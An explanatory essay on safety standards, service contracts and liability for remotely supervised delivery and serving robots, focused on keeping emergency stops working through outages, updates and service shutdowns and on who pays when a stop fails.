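The Robot Delivery Association's *遠隔操作型小型車 RDA安全基準等策定状況* (2023) summarises the safety standard on which the review is based. Applicants must declare how many robots one operator can supervise, and the association planned to ask them to justify designing the system for that number. The robot must tell the operator when it needs help, and two people must not be able to control it at once.

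Limiting the number of robots per operator is crude, however. Twenty robots that each need four minutes of help every two hours keep one operator busy two-thirds of the time, but if they each need it every 20 minutes, three operators cannot keep up. A limit on how long a robot may wait for help would be more useful to the public.

The association's operating guideline adds duties for the provider:

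- increase the number of robots only in steps that remain safe;
- use operators who have trained on the console they will use;
- have people ready to go to a robot that needs help on site;
- after a serious accident caused by a defect, stop operating until somebody has found the cause and fixed it;
- keep records, and report accidents and their causes to the association.

The fourth duty is the most valuable because it settles a decision in advance that a company with unhappy customers would find hard to make. Cruise, for example, kept its fleet running while it looked for the fault.

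South Korea's act on intelligent robots, which the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) administers, has a chapter on outdoor mobile robots that provides for safety certification, the revocation of certificates and a duty to buy insurance. The act also provides for administrative fines. Compulsory insurance helps an injured pedestrian even if the provider has no money. It can also improve maintenance if insurers ask for test records and charge more when there are none.

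### What KT's contract leaves open

Laws and standards leave much of the daily work to contracts. KT, a South Korean telecommunications company, supplies serving, disinfecting and indoor delivery robots made by other companies. KT (2024) publishes its terms of use, and in the July 2024 version they divide the work as follows:

| Matter | KT's terms |
|---|---|
| Repairs | The customer may not repair, exchange or alter the robot and must tell KT at once if it needs any of these |
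| Misuse | KT is not liable for damage from abnormal use or carelessness by the customer or anyone else |
| Breakdown | If KT is at fault and the robot is out of service for more than 48 hours, KT reduces the fee but doesn't pay for lost sales |
| Protective measures | KT may fit seals and a "kill switch", and the customer may not disable them |
| End of service | KT may close the service with 30 days' notice, for example because business conditions have changed |

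None of the 31 articles in KT's terms mentions an emergency stop. The kill switch appears in an article about preventing customers from tampering with the equipment, so it seems to protect KT's property and software. The terms do not specify when KT may use it. Switching a robot off remotely while it carries hot soup through a dining room could cause an accident, so the contract should require KT to let the robot park first.

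Forbidding customers to repair the robot makes sense because an amateur repair could disable the stop, but it means KT has to respond quickly. A restaurant that takes a robot with a broken stop button out of service could lose two days of its work without compensation, so the restaurant has a reason to keep using it. KT also charges 30,000 won for a service call if the customer caused the problem, and a manager who fears the charge may put off reporting a sticky button. A better contract would make every call about the stop free and reduce the customer's fee from the first hour the robot is out of service.

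Customers who rent KT's disinfecting robot get a visit every three months that includes a check of how the robot works. The rental terms don't specify whether the technician presses the stop button. If this visit were the only test of the stop, and hidden faults occurred at the rate in the earlier example, the stop would fail about 1.1% of the time.

Japanese delivery services can involve even more companies. *自動配送ロボット活用の手引き* (2024), a guide by Japan's economy ministry and the agency NEDO, describes one company that charges and maintains the robots, another that operates them remotely and a third that sends people to stranded robots. One company may fill several of these roles. When there are three companies, each may assume another tests the stop, so the contract should name the company responsible for testing it.

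The following division combines the roles in ISO 31101 with the duties that this kind of contract ought to assign.

| Party | Before the service starts | While it runs | After a stop or a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Supplies the failure rate, a test procedure and the stopping distances | Warns providers of faults and supplies safety updates | Investigates design and software faults |
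| Integrator | Measures the stopping distance again with the added equipment | Reports later changes to the equipment | Helps to find out whether the equipment caused the fault |
| Service provider | Assesses the site, trains staff and arranges any certificate or insurance | Tests the stops and keeps enough operators and call-out staff | Keeps the robot out of service until the cause is known and tells the manufacturer |
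| Remote operator | Trains on the console in use | Stays within the limit on robots per person | Talks to the people at the scene and sends help |
| Business using the robot | Shows every new employee the button | Keeps the button clear and reports faults | Secures people and leaves the robot stopped |

Bystanders are missing from the table because the service must not depend on them.

### Updates, cloud failures and the end of a service

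Many robots depend on the provider's or manufacturer's servers. Route planning may run on these servers, because a robot that loses its route can stand still, but the stop must not depend on them.

| Event | What must still work | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| A server or network fails | The button on the robot, the protective stops, the automatic stop when contact is lost and the means of freeing a person | New tasks and remote driving |
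| The robot installs an update | The button and the means of freeing a person, with the robot parked | Everything else |
| The customer stops paying | All stops, and enough driving to put down a load and park | Deliveries and other paid functions |
| The provider closes | All local stops, the test procedure and a safe way to move or dispose of the robot | Functions that need the provider's staff |

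An update can also damage a stop that has just passed its monthly test. The provider should install each update on a few robots first, test their stops and measure their stopping distances, then update the rest. In a fleet of 1,000, one technician can handle a fault in the first ten robots, but the same fault across the whole fleet could cause a repeat of what happened in Wuhan.

The problem is harder when a provider closes its service, because the robot's remote stop may stop working too. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was shutting down and that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would lose its main functions without the company's cloud servers. The company later released software that let owners with some technical skill run their own server. Moxie sits on a table and can hardly injure anyone, so families mainly lost money and a companion for their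 children. A humanoid that could still walk but could no longer be stopped remotely would be dangerous.

A robot that needs remote supervision to be safe should not start once that supervision ends. This will annoy its owner, but people on the pavement have no other protection from an unsupervised robot. A serving robot with good sensors and buttons could reasonably keep working if somebody takes over the tests. The provider can prepare for its own closure by depositing the test procedure, the reset codes and the last approved software with an independent company, which would then release them to customers.

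Under KT's terms, a restaurant can buy a serving robot for 20 million won but must also pay 50,000 won a month for normal service. The service ends with the contract period unless the customer signs a new contract. The terms don't specify which functions remain after that. Before paying, buyers should get a written answer on whether the stops will still work.

### Who pays when a stop fails

If a customer presses the stop button in a shop and the robot keeps pushing them against a freezer, several parties may be to blame. The manufacturer may have used a poor switch, the provider may have skipped its tests, or an employee may have known about the fault and failed to report it.

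The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against the manufacturer easier. The Union first adopted such rules in 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A company that sells a product under its own brand is liable for injuries without proof of fault, but not for money that customers lose, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains for AI agents. An injured shopper could therefore claim for a broken leg, but the shop could not use the Directive to claim for lost sales.

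The Directive treats software as a product. It also covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, which could include the server behind a remote stop. Manufacturers can be liable for a missing safety update if they control the updates. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as a robot does when its stop button fails to stop it.

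The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that the provider skipped its tests, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the provider afterwards. If the injured person was also at fault, the court may reduce the compensation.

A service provider is liable under the Directive if it puts its own name on the robot or substantially modifies it. Otherwise the injured person usually has to rely on national law and prove that the provider was careless and that this caused the injury. The formula for testing can help prove causation. If the contract required monthly tests and the provider tested once a year, the chance that the stop would not work was 12 times as high as it should have been. Monthly tests would have prevented about eleven in twelve such failures, so the missed tests were very probably to blame.

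If the provider tested every six weeks instead of the required four, testing on schedule would have prevented only a third of the failures. A court that asks whether carelessness more likely than not caused the injury might then reject the claim, even though the provider broke its contract. Dated test records could be better evidence than averages, for instance if they show that the fault already existed on the day of a missed test.

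In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made carelessness involving AI easier to prove, but it later withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. Lawmakers are still split over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

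Someone who claims that a robot's AI injured them by making a bad decision can hardly show what a careful company would have done differently with a neural network. If the stop button failed, the injured person needs much simpler evidence, such as when somebody last tested it, what they found and who knew. A rule requiring service providers to keep these records and show them to injured people would solve most of the problem of proving fault for a failed stop button, without any new theory of AI liability.
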